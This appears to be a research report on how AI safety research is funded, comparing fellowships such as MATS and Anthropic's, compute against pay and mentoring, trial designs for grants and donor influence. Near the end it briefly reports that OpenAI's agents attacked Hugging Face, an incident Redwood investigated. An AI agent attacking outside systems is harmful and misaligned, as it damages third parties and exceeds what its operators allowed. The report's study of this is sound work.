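OpenAI didn't announce the size of the stipend or the compute budget, so the cost of a place can't be calculated in the same way. It said fellows would receive API credits but no access to internal systems, which makes their position very different from that of the embedded assessors it admitted in November. The suggested subjects are broad, including privacy, ethics and the oversight of agents, and OpenAI also invited social scientists to apply.

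According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two internal safety teams. OpenAI must have planned the programme earlier, so the *New Yorker* article can't have been the reason for the programme, though it may have influenced the announcement date. More importantly, outside fellows can't replace an internal team, since they do not see unreleased models or the company's own training data.

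### MATS and its compute budget

MATS is older than either company's programme. Its pilot ran in the winter of 2021–22 with about five participants. One of its two founders, Oliver Zhang, also co-founded CAIS. Ryan Kidd, who took part in the pilot and is now co-executive director, described how MATS works in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026. The host disclosed that he had donated to MATS and that MATS sponsored the podcast.

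MATS's main programme lasts 12 weeks. In its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS promises fellows at least an hour a week with their mentor, who may work at a frontier company or a nonprofit. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly to help them plan their work and get past obstacles. Unlike Anthropic, MATS helps with US visas. It also provides housing.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026–27 | MATS, winter 2027 |
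|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 4 months | Just under 5 months | 12 weeks, then up to 12 months more |
| Pay | $2,100 a week | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend | $1,600 a week, plus housing and meals |
| Compute each month | About $10,000, shared with other research costs | About $15,000 | API credits and other support | Up to $16,000, or $8,000 for non-technical work |
| Compute for the whole period | $60,000 | $60,000 | Not announced | Up to $48,000, or $24,000 |
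| Mentors | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff | Researchers from many organisations |

MATS offered a compute budget of $12,000 for the whole summer 2026 programme. The new ceiling for technical fellows is four times as high, although Kidd had said that most fellows spent far less than $12,000. Fellows had to justify their spending with a project plan, and they rarely needed more. MATS has its own cluster, but fellows often rented GPUs elsewhere because their experiments needed unusual software. Some companies also donated API credits.

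MATS's reason for raising the limit so much is unclear. Experiments with agents are expensive, and GPU rental prices rose in early 2026, so demand may have grown after the interview. A high limit also costs MATS nothing unless fellows use it. The budget is therefore best read as a maximum, and Anthropic's $60,000 may likewise overstate what its fellows spend.

Twelve weeks is a short time to learn a subject and complete a study. MATS fellows can apply to continue for another 6 or 12 months at $7,680 a month, with more compute and mentoring. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and MATS accepts more than 80% of extension applicants. The longest extension brings a fellow's total support to about 15 months, which is long enough to follow up a first result or prepare to start an organisation.

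### Papers and jobs at Anthropic

More than 200 people had taken part in Anthropic's programme by the time it advertised its January 2027 cohort. Over 65% of them, or at least 130 people, had published work from the fellowship. The number of papers is probably lower, because several fellows often share one.

Anthropic previously gave a higher figure, saying that over 80% of fellows had produced papers. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a copy of the terms for its students, attributes that figure to one earlier cohort. If that was the first cohort and it had 10 to 15 members, the figure represents between 9 and 13 people, and one unfinished paper would have lowered it by 7 to 10 percentage points. The two percentages don't show that the programme has become less productive, because later fellows may have had less time to publish and producing a paper is easier than publishing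 one.

The employment figures have changed in a similar way. In the posting for its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a third-party guide, applies the 40% figure only to the first cohort. Anthropic now says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work on safety. Some people decline offers, so the share who received one may not have fallen.

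If all 200 fellows had finished, 35% would be 70 people. The true number may be somewhat lower, because the 200 probably include fellows who were still on the programme. Anthropic says it has helped many others find safety work elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. This is a large gap in the evidence, because those fellows would show whether the programme strengthens research outside the company.

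### Where MATS alumni went

MATS has followed its alumni for longer. It had 631 alumni by August 2026 and reported that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. Kidd had counted 446 fellows by early 2026, so 75% is about 335 people. MATS had previously reported 80% for alumni who finished before 2025. The small fall could be due to a harder job market or to the newest alumni having had less time to find a job.

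These percentages depend on whom MATS reached and how it defined safety work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) shows how much the first of these matters. It reports that 72 people replied to a 2024 survey, 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes, and that 78% of those who replied were doing alignment research. The response rate implies about 157 alumni altogether. Assuming the replies were accurate, the true share was 36% if none of the other alumni were doing alignment research and 90% if all of them were. It is almost certainly between these extremes, but people with good news are more likely to return a survey.

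The same survey gives the clearest account of alumni's work. As Richards summarises it, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in controlling AI systems, while 29% were researching independently. Many of the independent researchers would have depended on grants, so counting both groups as working in safety hides a considerable difference in job security.

MATS's more recent lists of employers mix frontier companies with nonprofits and public bodies. MATS reported that more than 200 alumni had gone to organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, but did not break down that total by type of employer. An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey gives a breakdown for 106 respondents. Pooled across cohorts, about 95% were at AI safety organisations and about 81% were at frontier laboratories. These categories clearly overlap, and the accompanying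 summary gives lower figures for safety organisations, so the analysis does not reliably show how many alumni work outside the large companies.

Smaller reports from MATS are less favourable and more informative. MATS reported that 22% of participants in its spring 2024 extension were taking a PhD and 17% had not found a job by that December. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to and succeeded. One participant co-founded Decode Research, a safety organisation.

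MATS's most distinctive result is the organisations its alumni have founded. MATS says that about 10% of alumni have co-founded safety organisations or companies, and it counts more than 30 new initiatives, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex, and companies such as Atla AI, Leap Labs and Theorem Labs. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn is now a MATS mentor and may be generous to the programme, but he is well placed to know how Apollo began. Apollo has since won funding from the AI Safety Fund and a place in OpenAI's embedded assessments.

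### Choosing people who would have succeeded anyway

The programmes choose their fellows carefully, which makes their results hard to interpret. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to around 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants, or about 5.5%. Kidd thought that Anthropic had accepted only about 2% of applicants to its programme, although he did not seem certain.

For its largest technical track, MATS scored applicants with the help of a language model:

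score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS also reduced the research-skills score of people whose experience was less relevant, so someone from a distant field kept only 60% of their score. The formula is a sensible way to find people who will produce good research in 12 weeks. It also selects people who were already more likely than other applicants to publish a paper or get a safety job, so their success rate would probably be high even if the fellowship had no effect.

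When MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would have done without the programme, 24% said they might have done alignment research alone, without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside the field. Fellows could choose more than one answer. Some might therefore have tried to do safety research anyway, while MATS may have drawn others away from unrelated jobs.

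Kidd has argued that MATS should be compared with a junior researcher getting a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping a mentor will answer their emails. He said many rejected applicants were proficient and could not find anything better. This is a reasonable case for the programme's value, though it comes from the person who runs it. Kidd agreed that a capable outside team would produce a better analysis than MATS could.

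Neither Anthropic nor MATS has published data on a comparison group. MATS could build one from its waiting list of applicants whom mentors ranked just below the cut-off. Some of them will have joined another fellowship, so the comparison would measure the benefit of MATS over the alternatives, not over no help.

Such a study still could not isolate the effect of compute, because every fellow also gets pay and a mentor. In the 2025 survey, alumni most often credited MATS with improving their skills and strengthening their CVs.

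### When the sponsor hires the fellows

Anthropic presents its hiring of fellows as a success, and its job posting asked for people interested in a full-time role. The fellows it hires get secure pay and, as employees, can study models that outsiders cannot. Their work may also have a more direct effect. One fellow's method for blocking a whole class of attacks after seeing only a few examples became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's more capable models.

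Critics of frontier companies count the same hires as a loss. They blame the companies for much of the risk and want more people who can examine them from outside. An Anthropic employee can't provide an independent check on Anthropic, however good their research is. Employees may also move from safety to building more powerful systems. MATS listed three alumni of its early programmes who reported working on capabilities, a very small share of all the alumni. Two of the three worked on pre-training at Anthropic, and one of them described the job as alignment and pre-training.

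External organisations struggle to compete for the same researchers. Kidd guessed that even a junior engineer at a frontier company might earn around $350,000 a year, while FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, paid research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000. Some nonprofits, including METR, pay much more. But a company that has worked with someone for four months and can double their salary has a strong advantage over most nonprofits.

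The fellowship also makes financial sense as recruitment. If a place costs $127,000 and 35% of fellows join, Anthropic spends about $363,000 on stipends and compute per hire, roughly a year's pay for one junior engineer by Kidd's figure. It also gets several months of research from every fellow. Anthropic's concern for the wider field may still be sincere, but it would have a good reason to run the programme even if no fellow ever worked anywhere else.

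Whether external research loses people when Anthropic hires fellows depends largely on what the fellows did before. An outside safety group loses a researcher if Anthropic hires someone who was about to join Redwood Research, but not if it hires a former web developer. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing fellows' previous jobs alongside their later ones. People can also contribute both at Anthropic and outside it. Cloud, one of the fellows on the owl experiment, has been a mentor at MATS.

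### Tools, funders and new organisations

The two established programmes, MATS and Anthropic's, both pass the test of published papers. MATS also has reasonable evidence that most of its alumni stay in the field, while Anthropic has such evidence only for the minority of fellows it hired. OpenAI's fellows do not finish until February 2027, so it is too early to apply any of the tests to them.

Fellows keep no machines after the fellowship, but some of their projects have produced useful software. Anthropic lists Petri, an auditing tool now maintained by Meridian Labs, among its fellows' work. Other fellows released a tool for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

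The company programmes depend on their sponsors. Anthropic could close its fellowship if it needed fewer recruits, and OpenAI has promised only a pilot. MATS has more than one source of money, and it became a separate nonprofit after outgrowing the organisation that first managed its finances. It still relies on companies, though, because many of its mentors work for them and could be told to spend their time on something else.

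MATS has also produced organisations that continue to do research, and Apollo is the clearest example. Anthropic names no organisation founded by its fellows. Its programme is younger, and fellows who might have founded one could instead take a well-paid job at Anthropic.

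## Compute compared with pay, training and mentoring: what the evidence shows

Because fellowships combine pay, mentoring and compute, their results can't show which matters most. Some researchers have asked AI scientists what holds them back, or studied what happens when a university acquires a supercomputer. Most of this evidence concerns AI research in general or other sciences, so it applies only indirectly to external safety researchers.

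### What AI researchers said they lacked

In June and July 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the US. The title of CSET's 2023 report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, is also its main conclusion. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results.

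CSET listed 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 who worked on AI in industry. It received 410 complete survey responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate below 2% if it wrote to everyone on the list. Of those who finished the survey, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

When respondents considered the project that had contributed most to their field, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, and 52% rated large amounts of compute that way. These ratings are weak evidence of what is scarce, because a researcher can consider skill essential and already have enough of it.

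More usefully, CSET asked what respondents would buy first if their current project's budget doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents also turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute. A shortage of compute therefore seems to shrink projects more often than it stops them, which is consistent with some CAIS users saying they could not have worked at the same scope without the cluster.

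Academics spent less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project but reported a similar number of GPU-hours. This may still be consistent with the compute divide, because academics may have used slower chips. Academics were also more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Those who already used a lot of compute were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues warned that this group would also be the most eager to take up new compute, so a scheme open to everyone could widen the gap between heavy and light users.

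When CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 people chose grants, 268 chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. Since a grant can pay for compute, people who chose grants may still have needed more compute. But some thought hardware was the wrong priority, and one wrote, "I want my tax dollars to fund 30-40 year investments in PEOPLE".

The survey is also old, having closed four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many researchers then changed what they studied. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of papers accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Heavy users of compute were a minority in CSET's sample but may make up a larger share of researchers now.

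CSET's list was also skewed towards people who had already published or found an AI job. It probably missed most of the newcomers whom fellowships try to reach, as well as anyone who left the field for lack of GPUs. CSET's public repository, *Compute Survey 2022*, contains the questions and analysis code but not the raw responses, so outsiders can't calculate separate results for safety researchers.

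### Newer surveys and the cost of applying

People tend to choose projects that suit their machines, so the number of GPUs they have is a poor guide to whether they feel short of compute. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of the 229 NLP researchers who said how many GPUs they had were using fewer than eight, and that 15 people had 86% of all the GPUs reported. Yet researchers at small companies, who were among those with the fewest GPUs, seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments.

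In a survey of scientists who use computing for research in Africa, 55% to 60% found their computing power, storage and networks insufficient, and 54% said the same of training and guidance (*Status of the Computing for Research in Africa*, 2022). The survey covered many sciences, but it shows that the two shortages can be about equally common. A donor who supplies only GPUs to such a group may leave many people unable to use them well.

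Getting compute also takes time, which Allen and Taufer argue is as scarce as money. They report that the share of proposals funded by the US National Science Foundation fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. If every proposal has the same chance, a researcher now needs to write about five per award instead of four. Researchers at universities with few administrative staff do more of this work themselves. A short application form can therefore help a small team considerably, even if the award is modest.

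The evidence on safety researchers comes mostly from individual cases. The departures from EleutherAI and the modest compute spending of most MATS fellows suggest that newcomers often need pay and guidance more than GPUs. Geodesic's experiments, however, depended on a supercomputer.

### Do universities with supercomputers do more research?

Surveys record what researchers believe they need. Economists and computer scientists have studied how compute affects researchers' output by comparing universities with and without supercomputers.

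*High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2010) compares 204 US institutions using the Top 500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers. The number of lists on which a university appeared correlated at 0.67 with its NSF funding and at 0.41 with its publications. This could be because better universities buy more compute.

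Apon and colleagues compared each university with its own past average, which removes lasting differences such as size and reputation. A one-point increase in a university's presence on the list was associated with $2.4 million more NSF funding in the same year (95% confidence interval: $0.8 million to $4.1 million), but with $3.1 million less two years later. The University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* attributes the decline to a failure to keep investing.

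That explanation doesn't fit the estimates well. If a university gains one point and keeps it, the estimates for the current year and the two before it add up to $2.0 million less funding than average by the third year, even though the university never cut its investment. Owning a supercomputer is unlikely to lower a university's funding. The timing of grants is a better explanation, since the data record the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded.

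The method also can't rule out the effects of other changes at the university. A university that hires several strong scientists may win more grants and buy a supercomputer in the same year. Apon and colleagues used student numbers to correct for the way funding and publications affect each other, but made no such correction for the decision to buy a computer.

A later study, *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon and Ngo, 2014), estimated, subject by subject, how efficiently universities turned their resources into research. Local supercomputers were associated with higher efficiency in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments with access were twice as efficient as those without, and that the advantage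 in civil engineering was 35%.

Few historians use supercomputers, so the result for history is a reason for caution. If history departments also did better, the machines may partly have been a sign of a well-run or wealthy university. The method found no effect in English, as expected for another field that rarely uses supercomputers. The lack of an effect in computer science is weak evidence about AI today, since the data come from before most university research on deep learning.

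Studies of individual papers have the same selection problem. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) describes a study suggesting that papers produced with XSEDE, a former US network of public supercomputers, were cited more than similar papers. But reviewers had to approve large requests for time on XSEDE, so stronger projects probably got more time.

In AI, the differences between papers with more and less compute are fairly small. Chen and colleagues found that 14.5% of the language-processing papers with the most GPU capacity were among the most cited, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Hao and colleagues compared papers accepted at the ICLR conference with 613 that were rejected or withdrawn. The unsuccessful papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar, so a lack of GPUs is unlikely to be the usual reason for rejection.

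### The return on a national supercomputer

Herr (2025), in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2*, estimates the return on the UK's ARCHER2 supercomputer at £8.30 for every £1 of public money, with a plausible range of £4.60 to £24.10. UK Research and Innovation's engineering council commissioned the evaluation to "demonstrate the impact and success" of the machine, so the brief was not neutral.

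The evaluation compares ARCHER2 with two hypothetical alternatives, one with no such national supercomputer and one in which the previous machine kept running. It does not follow researchers who were refused computing time. About 87% of the estimated benefit comes from assumptions about how much publicly funded research helps the wider economy, and Herr acknowledges that this part is very uncertain.

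Of the £511.5 million in public spending that Herr counts, £99.6 million paid for the computing service and £411.9 million for grants for research that used it. The public spent about £4 on research for every £1 on the service. The service's hosts also trained about 2,000 people. Herr argues that much of the benefit would disappear without people skilled enough to use the hardware, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole return to compute.

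### CAIS's models of field-building

CAIS commissioned models that compare ways of bringing people into AI safety research. They convert each programme's effects into quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as defending AI systems against deliberate attacks. Work by junior researchers or on less relevant topics counts for less, and the models allow for the chance that someone leaves the profession.

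They also discount future work by 20% a year, so six years of research done eight years from now count as much as one year done today. CAIS's reason is that early work in a small field can influence everyone who joins later.

The basic calculation is:

benefit = research years expected with the programme − research years expected without it

cost-effectiveness = benefit / cost in millions of dollars

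Suppose a hypothetical course for 100 students raises each student's chance of becoming a safety researcher by two percentage points, adding two researchers on average. If each works for ten years on topics half as relevant as the standard one, the course adds ten adjusted years. Discounting all ten as if they came eight years from now leaves 1.7. A small change in the assumed two percentage points would change the result considerably, and CAIS can observe that number less easily than any of the others.

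| Programme | Cost | Adjusted research years | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for young students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a machine-learning safety course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Competition to detect hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
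| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event's result implies that CAIS can buy a year of research for $35, which is hard to believe. That figure depends on how much one evening changes what established researchers go on to study. The ranking also changes with the discount rate, and CAIS described the models as a starting point for discussion.

These programmes don't include the GPU cluster, which cost $2.8 million in 2023 and had about 200 users by that November. To match Atlas, it would have to add 13 adjusted research years, or about three weeks of work per user. That seems quite achievable if the cluster saved people from waiting for GPUs. To match the student group, it would have to add 392 years, or almost two extra years of work per user for one year's spending, which is implausible. Whether the cluster looks like a good investment therefore depends heavily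 on which of these estimates one believes.

Adding compute to these models would also be hard, because they count researchers' time and treat programmes as independent. The value of a cluster depends on who is available to use it, and CAIS acknowledges that its models leave out such interactions.

### Why people and compute work best together

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more productive. A standard way to write this for research is:

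Y = A × Lᵃ × Cᵇ

Here Y is research output, L is skilled labour, C is compute, and A covers everything else that affects productivity. The exponents a and b determine how much output rises with each input. Pay increases L because it lets people work full-time. Training makes each person's time more effective. A good mentor could raise A by steering a team away from a question that isn't worth answering.

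Hao and colleagues' survey helps in choosing realistic values for the exponents a and b. The median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Running four GPUs for that long at $1.60 per GPU-hour costs about $19,000. Four people at $100,000 a year each would cost $135,000 full-time or $34,000 at quarter-time, so compute would be between 12% and 36% of the total. If teams divide their money sensibly and a and b add up to 1, compute's share of the cost should equal b. The example below uses 0.3 for b and 0.7 for a.

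Suppose a donor offers about $100,000 to a team of two researchers. The team could hire a third person or rent seven more GPUs for a year. Hiring multiplies output by (3/2)^0.7, a 33% increase. The effect of the GPUs depends on how many the team already has. For a team with four, they multiply output by (11/4)^0.3, a 35% increase.

| GPUs the team already has | Gain from seven more GPUs | Gain from one more researcher |
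|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 33% |
| 4 | 35% | 33% |
| 16 | 12% | 33% |

For a team with four GPUs, the typical number for an academic, extra compute and extra staff are nearly equal in value. A team with one GPU would benefit more from compute, while a team with 16 would benefit more from hiring. This may be why survey results from AI researchers are so mixed, since some respondents are short of GPUs and others are short of colleagues.

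Extra compute also adds less research where skilled labour is scarce, even when the percentage gain is the same. If ten researchers shared the four GPUs, seven more GPUs would still raise output by 35%, but that would be three times as much additional research as in the team of two.

The formula probably overstates the value of compute for very small teams, because it assumes that more GPUs always help. One person can design and interpret only so many experiments a week, and any GPUs beyond what those experiments need will sit idle. The formula also ignores thresholds, such as when a team needs 16 GPUs to hold a model and may get nothing from the first eight. It does not distinguish between GPUs and API credits. It covers a single year, so it misses the skills that people learn on one project and use on the next.

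AI agents complicate the argument because they can use compute to do some of a researcher's work, such as writing code, running experiments or, as with Petri, conducting audits. If the donor's $100,000 paid for agents that did half a researcher's work, the team's output would rise by 17%. For the team with 16 GPUs, that is a larger gain than seven more GPUs would bring, but only about half the gain from hiring. As agents improve, compute may partly substitute for salaries. Someone still has to choose the questions and check the answers, so experienced supervisors could become the main shortage.

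### How to test it

Anthropic could use a lottery among borderline applicants to award its credits, and a lottery would also give the clearest evidence on the effects of other kinds of support. The funder should still count winners who never use the award as winners, so that only chance determines who is in each group. Any large difference that later appears between winners and losers is then probably due to the award.

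The trial has to be big enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that succeed, for example by publishing a safety paper. If an award raised the share from 50% to 70%, 91 people in each group would be enough. A rise to 60% would take 385. If $1,000 in API credits raised it only to 52%, a trial would need about 9,800 in each group, and the credits alone would cost $9.8 million. Larger awards are therefore more practical to test, unless the funder measures something that credits affect more directly, such as whether people finish a planned experiment.

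A funder could also compare compute with pay by dividing applicants into four groups that get compute, pay, both or neither. This would test the complements argument directly. For the team with four GPUs in the example, compute alone raises output by 35% and an extra researcher alone raises it by 33%. If the effects added up, both would raise it by 68%, but the formula predicts 80%. Measuring a gap that small would take far more teams than measuring either effect alone.

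Most funders won't give grants by lottery, but they can compare funded projects with proposals that narrowly missed out, as the Alignment Project could with its shortlist. Reviewers presumably preferred the stronger proposals, so a fair comparison would match teams with similar review scores and earlier publications. With 60 funded teams and 41 unfunded ones, a study would reliably detect only a difference in success rates of about 28 percentage points or more. It would also measure the effect of the whole grant, not of compute alone.

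A cheaper test would be to offer each winner a choice between $10,000 in compute and $6,000 in cash. Anyone who takes the cash values the compute at no more than $6,000, and the funder could vary the cash offer to find the point at which people switch. Independent researchers without a salary would probably choose differently from professors, so the funder should report the two groups separately. The choices would show what people prefer, but the funder would still have to track the winners' work to learn which kind of support produced more research.

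## What remained when support ended: the cases compared

Few funders run trials of this kind, so for now the best evidence is what each kind of support has left behind. The table shows how the eight cases did on the five tests of lasting capacity. "Partly" means the evidence covers only some recipients or some of the work. "No" means nothing has appeared and the terms of the support make it unlikely that anything will. "Unknown" covers both missing records and support too recent to judge.

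| Case | Papers appeared | People stayed in the field | Equipment or software still maintained | Another funder now pays | An organisation outlived the first support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Anthropic API credits | Partly | Unknown | No | No | No |
| EleutherAI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NDIF and open-source tools | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Unknown |
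| US and UK public supercomputers | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences grants | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fellowships | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Sixteen of the 40 entries are unknown, and six of those are in the column on people. Most programmes count papers, but few report where their recipients work afterwards. Even the "yes" for fellowships is based mainly on MATS's own count of its alumni.

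### Salaries, software and organisations

EleutherAI and MATS left organisations behind, and both brought together people who mostly had no job in the field. EleutherAI's volunteers built models together and later found money for salaries. MATS gave newcomers a stipend, a mentor and colleagues, and some of them went on to found groups such as Apollo Research. In a university laboratory, in contrast, the professor already has a post and the students have a supervisor, so more GPUs can speed up their research without creating new places to work.

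Software lasted where someone kept working on it, as with TransformerLens and EleutherAI's training code. API credits left papers and whatever code the recipients published. The CAIS cluster also left mainly papers, but it may have contributed to NDIF. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists five pieces of supported work co-written by David Bau, who now directs NDIF, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, lead author of the NNsight paper, co-wrote one of them. Working on a shared cluster could have helped Bau's group see what other researchers needed, although he might well have built NDIF without it.

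Several cases cannot be properly judged until 2028, when NDIF's main grant and the Berkeley laboratory's compute grant both end. The longest Alignment Project awards will probably finish that year too.

The cases probably make compute support look better than it is. A group that used donated GPUs for a year and then broke up leaves few traces, whereas EleutherAI and Apollo are still publishing.

### What might make support last

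Two clear successes can't show which condition made the difference. Counterexamples are more useful because they can show that a condition isn't necessary, when a project lasted without it, or isn't enough, when a project failed despite having it.

**Several funders.** *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the safety nonprofit, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and said the mix of funders would let it offer long-term posts and withstand changes in funding. It did not say how much each funder gave, so one of them may provide most of the money.

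Many leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, according to Coefficient Giving, writing under its old name. That makes other donors' money more valuable:

extra money from the main funder = outside money × s / (1 − s)

Here s is the largest share of its budget that the group will accept from the main funder. At 50%, each outside dollar lets the group accept another dollar from the main funder, and at 40% it lets the group accept another 67 cents. If an outside donor withdraws $1 million from a group at its 50% limit, the group has to find a replacement or lose $2 million in total, including $1 million from the main funder.

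Having many donors did not make the AI Safety Fund secure. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names eight donors, all of whom relied on one manager. After that manager closed, the fund was left to spend what remained. A fund is more secure with two donors who give every year than with eight who each give once.

**Paid core staff.** EleutherAI supports this condition, since it nearly ended when its members were unpaid and recovered after more of them had funding. TransformerLens is a partial counterexample. The software survived two changes of maintainer with only intermittent pay, but it has not become an organisation that employs researchers.

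**A host university.** Steinhardt's post at Berkeley gives his laboratory a base that an independent group lacks. But a university can also close a group it hosts, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, says that the institute's annual funding had grown from about £1 million to several million, mostly from philanthropy, and argues that neither poor work nor a loss of funding was the reason for the closure. Despite its money and staff, the institute depended on Oxford's continued support. Universities can also be slow, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that safety research increasingly happens at companies and at nonprofits that can move faster.

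**Products that others depend on.** A product seems to help most in securing further support when its users need someone to keep updating it. When TransformerLens' maintainer asked for money, Neel Nanda paid, partly because his own projects would benefit. Governments used HarmBench, but CAIS still stopped admitting most new outside users to the cluster that supported it. People who download a free benchmark don't need to pay for the GPUs behind it.

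**Renewal terms known in advance.** Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. That is about $22.7 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. Epoch can hire people because of this commitment, and is roughly tripling its capacity. The Alignment Project announced a second round but did not open it, so an announcement is of little use unless the funder has committed the money. OpenAI's credits have clear terms for reapplying, but another $1,000 can't sustain an organisation.

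Many schemes end before renewal is considered. The Future of Life Institute lists a $10 million OpenAI grant scheme from 2023 and a one-off Anthropic programme from 2024 that paid third parties to develop evaluations. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, which argues for supporting the Long-Term Future Fund, says that schemes like OpenAI's are often short-lived and have large minimum grants. This argument serves the fund's interests, but the Alignment Project's lack of a second round is consistent with it.

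Of these conditions, the evidence is strongest for paid staff and a second source of regular income. A group with both can still close if someone else controls its legal existence, as the Future of Humanity Institute did.

### Do donors shape what researchers study?

Even a reliable donor can weaken outside research if the people it supports avoid questions it would dislike. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes this argument by comparing large technology companies with the tobacco industry. The tobacco companies' research council gave independent scientists hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the people in charge refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive.

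Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who need grants will adapt their questions to suit the people who award them, even if nobody plans it. They don't claim that technology companies have the same intentions as tobacco companies.

One study examined 267 computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to measure how widespread company money was. It determined the funding of 149, and 77 of those (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Depending on the funding of the other 118, the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The share was 58% both among faculty who had published on AI ethics and among AI faculty in general, so the figures give no sign that companies singled out ethics researchers for funding. They also can't show whether the money changed anyone's work.

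Research on social media provides better evidence about topics. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. They searched public records for recent funding, collaboration or employment that linked the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%.

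The papers with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This would be expected if company support draws attention towards users and away from the product. But companies may have chosen to work with people who already studied misinformation, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that company support changed what researchers studied.

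*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies which found that AI research has concentrated on fewer tasks and methods, especially when companies take part. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) traced funding through the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences. Large technology companies funded 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These figures don't show whether company-funded researchers held back criticism, and better equipment or better-known authors could explain some of the difference in citations.

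The main reply is that researchers do publish results that are awkward for their donors. Anthropic paid for its fellows' work on subliminal learning, which exposed a risk for any company that trains models on text written by other models. This is a fairly mild example, though, because the problem isn't limited to Anthropic's products.

Redwood Research has produced sharper criticism, but its target, OpenAI, is not a known donor to Redwood. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. If anything, this supports the case for funders that don't sell the models under investigation.

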